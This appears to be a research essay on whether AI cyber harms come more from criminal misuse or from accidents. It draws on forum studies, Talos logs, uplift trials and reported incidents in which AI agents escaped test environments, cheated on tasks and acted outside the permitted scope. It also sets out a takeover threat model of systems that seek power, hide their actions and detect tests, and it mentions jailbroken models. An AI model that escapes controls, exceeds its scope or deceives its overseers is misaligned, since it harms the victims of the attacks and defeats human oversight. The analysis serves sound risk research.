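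There is also evidence that models cheat outside hacking tests. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's agents cheated on internal tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened during real use. Twenty-one of the 24 came from Anthropic's published reports on its own models, so the list reflects which companies disclose incidents and can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Models do cheat in ordinary work, but the serious break-ins described here happened in tests.

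### Losing control altogether

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. The worry is what a more capable system would do if it behaved the same way.

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions humans make today, and people would be unable to stop them. He told the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

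Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to control it. He compared human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. He also said that a system can learn to give answers people like without pursuing the goals people intended.

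Christiano argues in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself, and that each improvement would then produce better automated researchers. He thinks this loop could lead to superintelligence within six months of full automation. Developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. If developers build superintelligence this way without better alignment methods, he expects people to lose control of it permanently.

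He also doubts that people could simply switch such a system off. He argues that it could recruit human allies and make it unclear whether an AI, a company or a government was causing the trouble (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Testing in advance might not reveal the danger, because models can already detect tests and adjust their behaviour.

Christiano's estimates of the risk of AI takeover have risen quickly. In September he put it at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three. By mid-November, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the one-year risk was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. In Toronto he put the three-year risk at roughly 50 per cent if companies developed AI as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he changed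 his mind partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Those results are evidence of the systems' capabilities, but they don't show how often the systems misbehave.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, argues that Christiano undermines his warning by sitting on the board of a company building the technology. That criticism is about consistency, and Christiano answers that he joined to reduce the risk. A better reason for caution is that he himself describes the September figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model that gives precise or stable estimates.

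The claim that accidents do more harm today is separate from the claim that they could end in a loss of control. Counting incidents and measuring the harm they cause can test the first claim but provides little evidence about the second, because Christiano's scenario involves systems that do not yet exist. A year of accidents that did little harm would not refute him, and the July break-in did not prove him right, since the agents got in one another's way and OpenAI was able to stop the runs. It would be more relevant to know whether training still reinforces cheating as models improve, whether monitoring catches it, and how soon AI can do AI research without people.

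## The case that AI changes less for small attackers than feared

Researchers who read criminals' own forums doubt that a lack of technical skill was what stopped most would-be attackers. If they are right, an AI tool that supplies the skill will add less crime than its abilities suggest. That would weaken the case for misuse as the bigger concern, which assumes that many people would attack computer systems if they knew how.

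For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from hacking and fraud forums. They collected 97,895 threads related to AI from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and analysed about 3,200 by hand. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. A smaller update covered the period to July 2026.

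The researchers compared what they read with two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name borrowed from science fiction, a packaged AI system lets one person do the work of a criminal gang. In "vibercrime", coding assistants bring in more beginners and save experts some time, but the business of crime stays much the same. The researchers found modest signs of both. The main uses of AI were junk websites that earn advertising money, social media bots and romance scams. Beginners who wanted to hack got more out of ready-made scripts than out of AI coding tools.

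### Hacking skill is one obstacle among several

Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill adds only a little to hackers' income, though it matters a great deal to their pride. Most of the work in a criminal business is administration, such as finding customers, keeping servers running and turning the proceeds into usable money while police and platforms try to prevent it. Forum posts from 2026 fit this account. Many users announced that they had finished software with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. In one typical thread about personal finances, people described supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

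A second study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), looked at where in the process criminals talk about AI. It analysed about 373,000 posts and comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a forum on the Tor anonymity network. Only 1,102 mentioned AI, and 682 of those were in the hacking community. The community about defrauding banks had three mentions and the one about laundering money had five. Both communities are small, but together they would have had about 52 mentions if AI came up at the same rate in all nine.

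Laundering also seems hard to reduce to a standard set of steps. Posts about it drew more replies than posts about any other stage. One explanation Sundriyal and colleagues offer is that each case depends on where the money came from, which country it has to reach and how it can be converted.

Counting mentions is a crude way to measure use, because someone who launders money successfully has good reason not to discuss it. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether they found a real limit or a delay. Their data also stop in January 2026, when Hughes and colleagues saw large numbers of forum members start using Claude for coding.

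By the summer of 2026, AI agents had begun to take on some of these other stages. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* describes an attack that the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer, in which one hacker used agents for most of a ransomware operation. The agents wrote the exploit code, stole the data and negotiated with the victim, so it is no longer safe to assume that extortion needs a human negotiator.

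The operation still went wrong at the ransom stage, as the sceptics would expect. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios that the AI may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attack had not encrypted the data in a way that allowed recovery. The attacker probably earned little, but the victim still lost the data. Failures like this may eventually lead criminals who want money to give up, but they won't discourage an attacker who only wants to cause damage.

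Avoiding arrest is also still difficult. Researchers told Axios that many early AI-assisted attackers left servers exposed, hid their activity badly or forgot to remove their prompts from the malicious code. Such mistakes help the police only after an attack, so they may protect later victims but not the first.

### Small attackers already had help

Hackers in the 1980s mostly built their own tools, according to Hughes and colleagues. Later, tool sellers found that customers struggled to use what they bought, and that they could earn more by running the tools as a service. Criminals came to specialise, so one group might break into networks and sell the access to another. An amateur could rent an exploit kit, which checks a visitor's browser for known flaws and attacks any it finds, or rent ransomware for a share of the takings. Amateurs could also buy stolen logins. Sundriyal and colleagues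 cite Genesis Market, which had traded about 1.5 million stolen digital identities before police seized it in 2023.

Some of the best tools came from governments. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed the month before. In May, ransomware called WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry, but anyone could download EternalBlue, and other criminals used it to mine cryptocurrency on strangers' computers.

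All this is part of the baseline against which uplift is measured, so AI has less to add. Products sold as AI for criminals have often added very little. The apparent makers of one told a forum that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Hughes and colleagues studied threads up to the end of 2025 and found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malicious code.

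The weakness in this argument is that an exploit kit stops working on anyone who has installed the fix, whereas an agent can change its approach during the attack. The agent in the JadePuffer case rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and continued the attack.

The lack of evidence on criminal forums that AI attack tools work well is also less persuasive than it was. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join. They acknowledge that more skilled criminals may talk in private, but argue that if the tools worked well, people would be selling them openly. In July 2026, Meredith Burkart of the security company Halcyon told Axios that underground markets were selling AI attack tools, along with jailbroken models, whose safeguards have been bypassed. That doesn't prove the tools work, since criminals were selling useless ones in 2023. But the claim that AI helps an attacker no more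 than a good script would is out of date. The JadePuffer agent did more than run a script, and the case of the inexperienced attacker who broke into at least 14 companies is hard to reconcile with that claim.

### Experts gain more than beginners

In a study published in 2026, Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, got a closer view of what attackers do with AI. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep logs on the machines where they run, and Talos examined some that careless attackers had left behind, along with the instruction files and programs found with them. It judged each person's skill from the questions they asked and the quality of what they built. Talos doesn't say how many attackers or sessions it studied, so its findings are a set of cases and can't show how often AI-assisted attacks succeed.

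The novices got something that worked and then got stuck. One of them wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic and appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send it, but did not seem to understand the model's code. The model supplied a basic version of the tool, but its replies grew more wary as the work went on, and the user had to argue at length for each repair. A more experienced user, whom Talos took for a junior-to-intermediate security tester, had the AI try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, but none worked.

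The advanced users built far more. One group's system, Hephaestus, divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and ran campaigns without a human operator, from the first search for a target to lasting access. Talos found evidence of a series of successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia. Other skilled users had set up pipelines for finding zero-days, which they could report or sell. The 2025 finding that nobody on the forums was using AI to discover new flaws is therefore out of date, but only for people who were already good at finding them.

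The cases in between are the most interesting, because they separate skill at running an operation from skill at writing code. One man knew the bulk email business well but was a weak programmer. He told the AI what he wanted, sometimes in as few words as "u do it", and it built and ran a mailing system designed for tens of millions of addresses. The system was full of faults. Its email authentication failed throughout the period the logs cover, and the AI spent much of its time repairing its own earlier changes. Even so, he didn't have to hire a programmer. A French-speaking operator, also better at attacks than at code, had AI turn published research on a known flaw into a tool for collecting passwords and keys. The operator got data from 54 of the 9,180 machines on the target list.

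Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. The cases support this, but part of the result comes from the method. If investigators judge attackers' skill partly by what they built, those who built impressive things will tend to be rated as skilled. The sample also leaves out anyone careful enough to delete the logs. Controlled trials avoid both problems by measuring skill beforehand.

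Even if Talos is right, small attackers could still gain a lot from AI. A low-resource attacker may lack money and staff but have plenty of skill, such as a capable person working alone with a dozen AI agents. The finding weakens the case for fearing a million new hackers more than the case for fearing a few thousand existing ones who can each do the work of a team.

The forum study and the Talos study reached different conclusions about safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found forum users complaining, from late 2024 onwards, that tricks for getting round the safeguards seldom worked for more than a week. Talos found that the safeguards gave little protection and that most attackers got the help they wanted. Both could be right about the people they observed, because those who complain on a forum have often failed, while the logs of a working attack tool come from someone who managed to build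 one.

### Defenders can use the same models

A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine government organisations used frontier models to search their published code. They recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding before staff costs. Some of the weaknesses were already known and had other protections in place. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. *Mythos, Measured* (Mundakkal, 2026) traces 271 fixes in a single version of Firefox to one evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations.

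Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when attackers and defenders both search harder, attackers gain at first, while there are gaps to exploit, and defenders gain later, once the gaps are nearly closed. Their intuition comes from border walls. A wall along a whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an invader can go around the half-wall.

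For software, they imagine a system with a fixed number of flaws, N. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, also at random. A flaw that both have found is no use to the attacker, because the defender fixes it. Each of the attacker's flaws has a D/N chance of being one that the defender found too, so the number left over is, on average:

attacker's zero-days = A × (1 − D/N)

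Suppose there are 100 flaws. If the attacker and defender each find 10, they will mostly find different ones, and the attacker will have nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker will have 25. If each finds 90, the defender will have missed only 10, and the attacker will again have nine. The middle column of the table uses this calculation. The last column changes one of the paper's assumptions by supposing that the victim installs only half the fixes.

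| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Left for the attacker if defenders fix all they find | Left for the attacker if the victim installs half the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that twice the effort finds twice as many. They report that the rise and fall still occurs under reasonable changes to these assumptions. They also suggest that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders, because defenders would fix the flaws that both sides find. But defenders win in the long run only if they find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

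When the strongest models arrived, neither attackers nor defenders were probably close to finding every software vulnerability. Borah (2026) mentions in *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* that Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

The last column of the table matters more for the victims of small attackers. When a victim installs half the fixes or fewer, every increase in searching on both sides leaves the attacker better off. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related objection to Garfinkel and Dafoe, that the later advantage to defence depends on organisations investing in it. Many small organisations have nobody responsible for this. The British trial had help from national security specialists, and according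 to its own account, finding a flaw isn't enough, because people still have to check each result and get the repair into use.

Publishing a fix can even help attackers for a while, because comparing the old code with the new shows them where the flaw was. Microsoft's fix had been available to WannaCry's victims for two months before the attack. Firefox updates itself by default, so most users soon get Mozilla's fixes, but a clinic with an old server and no technician may never install the fixes for its own software. These differences are a good reason not to look for a single verdict on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several different things, including cost, difficulty and the extent of the damage, and questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance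 favours.

Speed matters as well as the number of flaws. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attacker who must get past several defences before the defender notices, and finds that the risk of a breach depends more on the relative speed of the two sides than on the number of attacks. If there are five defences and the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of beating the alarm at each, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. If a faster agent raises that chance to 20 per cent, 32 in 100,000 succeed, as though there were 32 times as many attackers. The same arithmetic can help defenders who slow the intruder down, for example by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers also often work slowly to avoid setting off alarms, so they may not be able to use an agent's full speed.

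### How quickly people take up a new tool

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the broadest argument for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting them each happen at their own pace, and that adoption requires people and organisations to change how they work. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, and people and organisations to stay in control of AI systems. Applied to crime, their argument implies that a model's score on a hacking test is a poor guide to next year's break-ins, because criminals have to fit the model into how they already work.

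Early evidence supported this view. Sundriyal and colleagues found that mentions of AI on Dread rose from 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month after it, but the first mention in the laundering community came 27 months later. Hughes and colleagues think criminals may be slower than legitimate firms to develop new methods because they lack outside investors and can't easily share what they learn.

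"Decades" now looks wrong as a forecast of how long criminals would take to adopt AI. Forum members took up AI coding in large numbers from January 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT and at about the same time as the software industry. Most used it for ordinary programming, and Hughes and colleagues saw no upheaval in the hacking business by July. But Talos later described attackers' use of AI as "exploding", and Anthropic's September report described lone attackers doing the work of whole teams. The prediction that AI would not make most small attackers rich has held up better than the prediction that they would barely use it, which has failed.

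Slow adoption may even favour attackers. It is mainly organisations that adopt slowly, because they have to agree budgets, train staff and keep old systems running, whereas someone working alone can switch tools in an afternoon. The hospitals, councils and small firms defending against such attackers are the kind of organisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to change slowly.

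## The case that the division itself misleads

In the arguments so far, every harmful event is either misuse or an accident. In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, objected that this division covers only the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved, and leaves out the pressures that made the harm likely. They proposed adding a "structural" perspective, which covers how a technology changes people's incentives and how incentives such as competition affect the way people build and use it.

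### Causes before the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would barely reduce the danger, because other people face the same pressures. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than what set off the snow. People who think in terms of either misuse or accidents assume that changing one person's behaviour would make a large difference. They will want to change a criminal's motives or cut off access in the case of misuse, and to have a more careful or competent engineer in the case of accidents.

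Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clearest example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on a state being able to strike back after a nuclear attack. If AI helped a rival track its missiles and submarines, the state might fear losing them to a first strike. That would give it a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. A resulting war might involve no AI weapons, no malicious user and no malfunction, yet AI would have made it more likely. They say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

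The same thing could happen with hacking. Many analysts worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders. If it does, each state has more reason to break into its rivals' networks before they break into its own. A state that discovers an intruder can't easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, so it may escalate. The break-ins would be deliberate, but one state's restraint would not remove the pressure on the others.

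Both examples are about states, so they have little bearing on low-resource attackers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point about the incentives behind apparent accidents is more relevant. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned it off. The engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

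The same commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation for the recent break-ins during AI tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, also ran a hacking test without purpose-built monitoring, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Competition may still have contributed, for example by leaving testers little time with each new model.

### Whether "accident" excuses people who took the risk

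In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects to using either term for existential risk (x-risk), the possibility that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. He expects developers to be reckless unless someone regulates them, because most people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. If a developer sees the danger and goes ahead anyway, calling the result an accident wrongly suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, and calling it misuse wrongly suggests that someone planned it out of malice.

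Some writers do use "accident" in the way that worries him. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as failures that happen even though developers mean well and follow reasonable safety practices. Under that definition, a break-in during a carelessly run test would be neither misuse nor an accident.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. His example was someone who drives with their eyes closed on a dare and accidentally crashes through the front door of an IKEA. He noted that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes wanted a term for an AI system killing everyone when the people who switched it on did not want that. In his experience, newcomers keep assuming that warnings about extinction must be about people who want to cause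 it.

Rob Bensinger, another participant, objected to replacing "accident" with "recklessness". He argued that researchers who don't feel reckless would decide the warning wasn't about them, and that the discussion would shift from the AI system to its developers' state of mind. His own complaint about "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident, and suggested "unintentional" as a better word. Byrnes conceded that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories for extinction risk. If two countries' AI systems wiped out humanity in a war, the systems might have worked as designed, and he would not necessarily call either side's behaviour misuse. He still saw a fairly solid line between what designers wanted and what they never wanted. Krueger doubted even this, because it would be odd to say the designers in the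 war example intended everyone to die.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned that calling a problem "structural" could excuse people even more than calling it an "accident" does. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas a structural problem sounds like nobody's fault. Krueger called this a good point.

Much of this disagreement is about connotations, and most of it goes away if we ask separately what people intended and how much they were at fault. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, lists five levels of culpability that lawyers use. The examples in the table are invented.

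| Level | What the person wanted or knew | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | A criminal tells an agent to lock a clinic's files |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect | A tester runs an agent knowing it will knock a stranger's server offline |
| Recklessness | Knew the harm might follow | A tester knows an agent has escaped before and runs it again without new precautions |
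| Negligence | Should have known | A tester never checks whether the practice network is connected to the internet |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | An agent escapes from a well-monitored test through a flaw nobody had reason to suspect |

In the broad sense of harm that nobody intended, "accident" covers the last three levels, which does not imply that nobody was to blame.

### Four mixed cases

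A criminal's agent may do more damage than the criminal wanted. In the JadePuffer ransomware attack, a person set up the operation, provided the servers and chose the victim, according to a Sysdig researcher quoted by CyberScoop. The Next Web (2026) reported that the victim's data was unrecoverable because the agent apparently never saved the decryption key. The attacker probably didn't intend this, because victims have less reason to pay a criminal who can't restore their files. None of the damage would have happened without the attack, but the model developers' safeguards might also have prevented it by stopping the agent.

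Misuse is the right label here, since there would have been no attack without the criminal. Bensinger suggested calling it an accident when someone tries to become a dictator with AI and fails to control it, because the person's aim no longer affects the outcome. This makes sense for a system that has escaped everyone's control, but the JadePuffer attacker's aim decided who got hurt. It also matters which part of the problem we fix, because an agent that followed its user's wishes more faithfully would have saved the key and been a better tool for extortion.

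Laboratory tests are harder to classify. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's NCSC, told Scientific American that people had lumped together several different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment, Anthropic and Meta had connected their test environments to the internet by mistake, and the AI Security Institute had switched off safeguards and allowed internet access on purpose. All of these were accidents in the broad sense, because no tester wanted a stranger attacked, and the testers were also best placed to prevent them.

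They were not equally at fault, though. A wrong network setting looks like negligence, but OpenAI's conduct looks closer to recklessness because staff let the test continue after a warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and staff decided the test could go on. They may not have understood how serious the activity was.

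US law may not treat this as recklessness. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, if it turns safeguards off while leaving a capable model some outside connection. But the provision they rely on applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without permission and recklessly damages it. The break-in itself must be intentional, so Marcus Hutchins's point about OpenAI's possible lack of intent still applies. The lawyers cite a case in which a court allowed a claim against Porsche over unintended damage from a remote software update, but Porsche had meant to send the update, so the comparison is weak. No court has yet ruled on how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the break-in.

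A person who chooses to release a self-spreading program, or worm, may have no control over where it goes next. Cohen and colleagues point to the Morris worm, whose author lost his appeal in 1991 even though the worm had spread and done damage without further direction from him. Releasing a worm meant to enter other people's computers is misuse, even if it spreads further than planned. Its author is best placed to prevent the damage, though victims who have installed the right fixes may escape it. If a researcher builds the same worm on a closed network and it gets out through a faulty setting, that is an accident. The program and the damage could be identical in both cases, so investigators would need to know how the worm got out. If an AI model chose the worm's targets, the author's intentions could be even harder to establish, because the worm might attack organisations the author had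 never heard of.

When a model is stolen, the thief may only want to sell it, the buyer may want to attack someone, and the developer wants neither. An attack by the buyer is misuse, but the developer could have made the theft harder. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, recommend limiting how many people can access a model's parameters on their own. Poor security is the developer's fault, but it is neither misuse nor a failure of the AI system.

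A leak can also begin with an employee who publishes the parameters by mistake. Most people would call that an accident, although the AI system has done nothing, and any attack that follows is still misuse. If a company publishes the parameters deliberately to improve its reputation, there is no accident, but the company's incentives have helped later attackers. Shah and colleagues also imagine a model that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own parameters, a case in which they would use remedies for both misuse and misbehaving AI.

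### Choosing remedies and counting losses

The division still helps in choosing remedies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) matches intentional harm with measures such as checking customers' identities and disrupting malicious users, and unintentional harm with investigating failures and holding people accountable for them.

"Accident" is too broad a category for this purpose, though. Shah and colleagues call it misalignment when a system knows it is causing harm the developer did not intend, and a mistake when it doesn't know. They define "knowing" loosely enough to include biases a model picked up in training. An agent that misreads a folder name and deletes the wrong files has made a mistake, and ordinary testing and gradual release can make such errors rarer. An agent that recognises an attack as out of scope and takes part anyway is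 misaligned. Shah and colleagues would treat a model that might do this like an employee who can't be trusted, by limiting its access and monitoring it. They think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment.

Intent also matters for blame. An extortionist deserves more than a careless tester, though the tester still deserves some. Martin argues that people create agents and assign their tasks, so people must take responsibility for what the agents do.

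The categories work less well for adding up risk. Shah and colleagues warn that their categories overlap and leave gaps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say the same in *International AI Safety Report 2026* about their own division into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Suppose a thief steals a model from a laboratory with poor security and does $10 million of damage with it. The loss required both the thief and the poor security, so if we attribute $10 million to each, we get $20 million, twice the real loss. If the laboratory neglected security because it was racing a competitor, we could attribute another $10 million to competition.

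For this reason, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* argues that it makes no sense to ask what share of the risk is structural, since any risk can have structural causes. A better question is how much changing people's incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other remedies.

Putting each incident in only one category avoids counting a loss twice, but which category costs more may then depend on how we classify the mixed cases. Suppose clear misuse costs $40 million in a year, clear accidents $35 million and mixed cases $10 million. If we count the mixed cases as misuse, misuse costs more, at $50 million to $35 million. If we count them as accidents, accidents cost more, at $45 million to $40 million. Neither count would include the nuclear war that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, in which nobody misuses an AI system and no AI system fails.

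## How much AI helps people in controlled trials

However we classify the mixed cases, the fear of misuse depends on AI making attackers more successful. Researchers can test whether it does by giving people the same hacking task and randomly choosing who can use AI.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking competition, 120 teams using AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. But the organisers had not assigned the teams at random. At another competition, agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* concludes that the people who brought agents were the ones who needed help least. If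 we compared users with non-users there, we would mistake the users' existing skill for an effect of AI. Random assignment balances skill between the groups, apart from chance differences.

In an early study, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, attempted hacking challenges using the company's Llama 3 405B model as a chatbot. The model did not significantly raise completion rates compared with search engines, and novices benefited only marginally. Success varied so much from person to person that the study could have detected only a large effect.

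### The RAND trial

Britain's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that make up a complete attack. Only half the participants could use AI models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

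Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The 18-point gap mentioned earlier, between novices with and without AI, was on the easiest chain. Among technical participants, the gap was 5 points. The gains in completed chains were generally not statistically significant, so luck alone could plausibly explain them.

An example shows how much room there is for luck. Dividing 157 people evenly into novices and technical participants, with and without AI, would put about 40 in each group. Suppose 48 per cent of the novices with AI finished the chain and 30 per cent of the novices without it. The standard error measures how far luck typically moves the difference:

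standard error = √(0.48 × 0.52 / 40 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 40) ≈ 0.107

The 95 per cent confidence interval here, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about −3 to +39 percentage points. Such a result would be compatible with AI slightly hindering novices or more than doubling their success rate.

A null result therefore doesn't prove that AI had no effect. If the true gain were 18 points, a trial with 40 people per group would find a significant difference only about four times in ten. Raising that to eight times in ten would take about 110 people per group. Detecting a gain of 5 points, say from 60 to 65 per cent, would take nearly 1,500 per group. A small trial can still rule out a very large effect. In the example, a gain of 50 points would lie well outside the interval.

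The trial is even less able to detect small gains on the harder chains. If 40 people try something and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 7 per cent, because at that rate 40 failures in a row would happen about one time in 20. The trial could therefore miss a rise from almost zero to 7 per cent, which could matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying.

The trial also can't settle whether novices gain more than skilled people. Novices gained 18 points and skilled people 5, but under similar assumptions, the interval for that 13-point difference runs from about −17 to +43. Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence as limited, and it is too weak to overturn the conclusion of Cisco's Talos researchers that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them.

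AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. If a later stage is the bottleneck, this could increase the number of people who start an attack without much increasing the number who finish.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not the finishers, because AI can change who finishes. For example, three novices might finish in four hours each without AI. With AI, three equally able novices might finish in two hours each, and two weaker ones, who would otherwise have failed, might finish in six. AI would have doubled the able novices' speed, but the average time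 among finishers would fall only from 4 hours to 3.6.

Safeguards slowed some participants down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and one in five AI users needed three or more follow-ups after a refusal. These delays belong in the result if we want to know how much public models help novices. The trial would be a poorer guide to what someone could do with a model that rarely refuses.

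### A trial with experienced testers and an agent

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission and reporting the weaknesses. They matched the participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and chose at random which member of each pair could use an AI agent. Matching makes a small trial more informative because it compares people who would probably have done about equally well without AI.

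None of the participants was a true novice. In each group of 20, three had extensive experience of real-world testing and ten had worked independently for a sustained period. Only one was in the lowest category, which still required practical experience on a project.

Participants had eight hours to attack identical copies of a simulated company network. They knew only the address of an entry point and which targets they were allowed to attack. The network had an outer zone, which anyone could reach, and three internal networks behind a firewall. The AI group used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, instead of Anthropic's models. Yu and colleagues chose this combination partly because it did not often refuse requests during authorised testing. The model cost roughly $7.50 per participant, about 5 per cent of what they paid each person.

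Experts checked each weakness that participants reported and scored it from one point, for information with no demonstrated impact, to eight, for complete control of a target. Yu and colleagues also ran the same agent once without a person, under the same conditions.

| Result | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | n/a |
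| Mean number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal networks | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Total actions outside the scope | 505 | 8 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI got the higher score. If AI made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about four times in 10,000. The share of people who reached the internal networks was 50 percentage points higher with AI. If we ignore the pairing, a rough 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from 24 to 76 points. The trial had about a quarter as many people as RAND's, but the effect was large enough to detect.

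However, the highest score, 158, went to someone without AI, while the best AI user scored 135. The group without AI also found 16 weaknesses that the AI group missed, 11 of them in the two most serious categories.

Of the 13 AI users who got into the internal networks, 12 entered through the same application. Two people without AI got in by attacking the network gateway, which no AI user managed to do. This gives some support to the objection that a thousand attackers with the same tool are less dangerous than a thousand with different ideas. Securing that one application would have stopped most of the AI users who got in, at least for a time.

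### What the person added

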